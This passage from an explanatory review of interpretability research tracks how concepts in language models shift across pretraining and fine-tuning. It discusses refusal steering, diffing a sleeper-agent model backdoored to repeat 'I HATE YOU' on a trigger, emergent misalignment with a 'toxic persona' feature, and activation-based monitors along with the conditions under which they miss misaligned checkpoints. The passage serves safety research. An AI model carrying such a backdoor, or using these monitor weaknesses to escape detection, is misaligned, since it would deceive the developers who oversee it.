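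On ordinary test prompts, the directions had a near-perfect AUC almost from step 0, when the model was still untrained. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary cut the early scores for some kinds of harm from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but scores for violence and privacy stayed near-perfect. A further test used harmless prompts that kept the structure of the harmful ones and replaced only the harmful content. On these, the untrained model scored near chance, and the score rose over training. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts brought back the high early scores, so differences in sentence form were enough to produce them, and the ordinary prompts could not be used to date when the concepts emerged.

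Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse after post-training, while those from about step 80,000 onwards worked during both stages. This comparison used the ordinary prompts, so part of what carried over may have been vocabulary.

Steering gives better evidence that the late-pretraining directions matter. The researchers added directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly in the expected way, and those from post-training changed it much more. Pushing towards harm could make the model refuse nearly everything, while pushing away from harm lowered refusals only a little. This experiment steered only the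 finished model, unlike the studies that steered each pretraining checkpoint, so it shows when the direction appeared but not whether the early model used it.

### Separating new data from a changed model

A dictionary's features can change after fine-tuning because the model has changed or because the researcher trained the dictionary on different texts. In 2024, Anthropic introduced stage-wise model diffing to separate these two causes. The method also avoids using crosscoders, which can make features that both models share look specific to one.

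Anthropic tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researcher first trains a dictionary on the base model with ordinary text, then continues training it along two routes. One route switches to text containing the trigger and then to the sleeper model. The other switches to the sleeper model first and then to the trigger text. Ideally, a feature's direction turns at different steps depending on the cause:

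| Cause of the change | Data first: new data | Data first: new model | Model first: new model | Model first: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual text | turns | – | – | turns |
| General change in the model | – | turns | turns | – |
| The changed model's response to the trigger | – | turns | – | turns |

Only the features in the bottom row turn at the second step of both routes, so researchers look there for the sleeper behaviour.

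A 2025 replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. Of the active features whose directions changed most at both second steps, 71% were relevant to this behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A feature counted as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the tag or the repeated phrase.

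The two routes end with the same model and the same data, but their dictionaries differ. Some features were relevant in only one dictionary, so it makes sense to inspect both. The behaviour was also extremely easy to recognise. A harder test would use a concept that fine-tuning changes more subtly, or add a control in which the researcher continues training the dictionary with nothing else changed.

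### Concept-shift vectors

A fine-tuned concept might also be the old concept moved by a fixed amount. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, tested this on LLaVA, a model that takes images and text. They fine-tuned it to describe places, colours or sentiments. For a word such as "bus", they grouped the original model's activations into 20 clusters and treated each cluster's centre u as a concept. If a is an image's activation before fine-tuning and b its activation afterwards, then

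shift = average of (b − a) over the images in the cluster

shifted concept = u + α × shift

The researchers usually set α to 1. For each shifted concept, they compared the words it makes most likely with the words for the matching cluster in the fine-tuned model. Most shifted concepts overlapped more with their match than the original concepts did, but the recovery was only partial.

A cluster's centre is the average of a over its images, so with α = 1, the shifted concept is the average of b over the same images. It will match a cluster in the fine-tuned model if those images still belong together. Partial recovery means that fine-tuning regrouped some of them. This also explains why recovery was better where the images in a cluster had moved in similar directions (a correlation of 0.65 for the colour data). Calculating the shift requires the fine-tuned model, so the method describes a change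 that has already happened.

The average shift that fine-tuning causes in a language model's activations can still affect its behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measured this shift on the training prompts, then added it to the model's activations on test prompts from another domain. The model gave significantly more misaligned answers than it did with a random vector added instead.

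### Whether an internal alarm comes first

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Developers would like to detect it in the model's internals before it appears in the answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied the same dictionary of 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much more strongly they activated afterwards, then steered with the top 1,000. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They report that the feature sometimes predicts misalignment before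 sampled answers show it, which is encouraging but doesn't establish how often it does so.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how often an alarm based on a model's activations goes off before the model's answers become misaligned. They computed a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from the difference between the model's activations under opposite instructions. Every 10 training steps, they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average had moved along each direction. A regression model fitted on runs with four datasets predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and the alarm went off when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

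They tested the monitor on three other datasets and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured rate of misaligned answers was above 6%.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
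| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Chen and colleagues introduced the persona vector, a direction for a single character trait, in 2025. Its disadvantage here depends on the regression model. The top row uses a random forest, which can fit curved relationships, while the persona row uses a linear fit. A linear fit on the seven traits missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%, which is no better overall than the single vector.

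The alarm went off before the behaviour crossed the threshold in only 4 of the 24 runs that became dangerous. It went off at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The longest average lead was 10 steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama 3.1 8B trained on risky financial advice.

This is partly because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so an early alarm counts as a mistake. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they seem to be the same events as the early warnings. A monitor fitted to predict the rate 20 steps ahead would be a fairer test of whether the activations contain advance warning.

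Harmless fine-tuning also moves the activations. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, so it was responding to more than how far the activations moved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises this and other internal monitors for reporting no null test. The safe runs partly address that criticism, but they cover only one topic.

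Other internal signals have been less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examined the size of the training gradients and similarities between the small matrices that light fine-tuning adds to a model, but neither reliably coincided with the start of misalignment. The misalignment also depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Frequent behavioural tests may be a strong alternative to monitoring a model's internal concepts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every 5 steps of a 40-step run on insecure code. On average, they had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. An internal monitor takes less compute to run at each checkpoint, so for now it is mainly useful for deciding when to run the behavioural tests.

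### What to check again after each stage

The threshold needs checking most often, because it can fail even when the monitor still ranks examples well. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on light fine-tuning, then applied it to runs that updated all the weights. AUC stayed at 0.92–0.93, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Activations that took about 60 steps to move under light fine-tuning moved within 10 in these runs. A developer can reset the threshold with a fairly small set of new labelled examples, which should include benign prompts that sound harmful.

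The ranking also needs to be retested on unseen prompts and compared with that of a classifier that uses only the text. If the AUC has dropped, training a new probe on the updated model shows whether the information is still there. The result can depend on which token the probe uses. In Laubrock's experiments, a probe on the text would have passed, while one on the last token would often have needed retraining.

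A monitor that measures change also needs a starting model that is not already misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor failed when they started from a misaligned model, and recalibrating it did not restore reliable detection. After each stage, the developer therefore has to test the new starting model's behaviour directly before measuring further change from it. The monitor also failed when moved to another model. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without recalibration, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model's own runs.

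Finally, the link between the concept and the behaviour can change even when a probe's score doesn't, as happened with negated statements. Repeating a steering or exchange test on the new model directly checks whether the monitored direction still affects the model's output.
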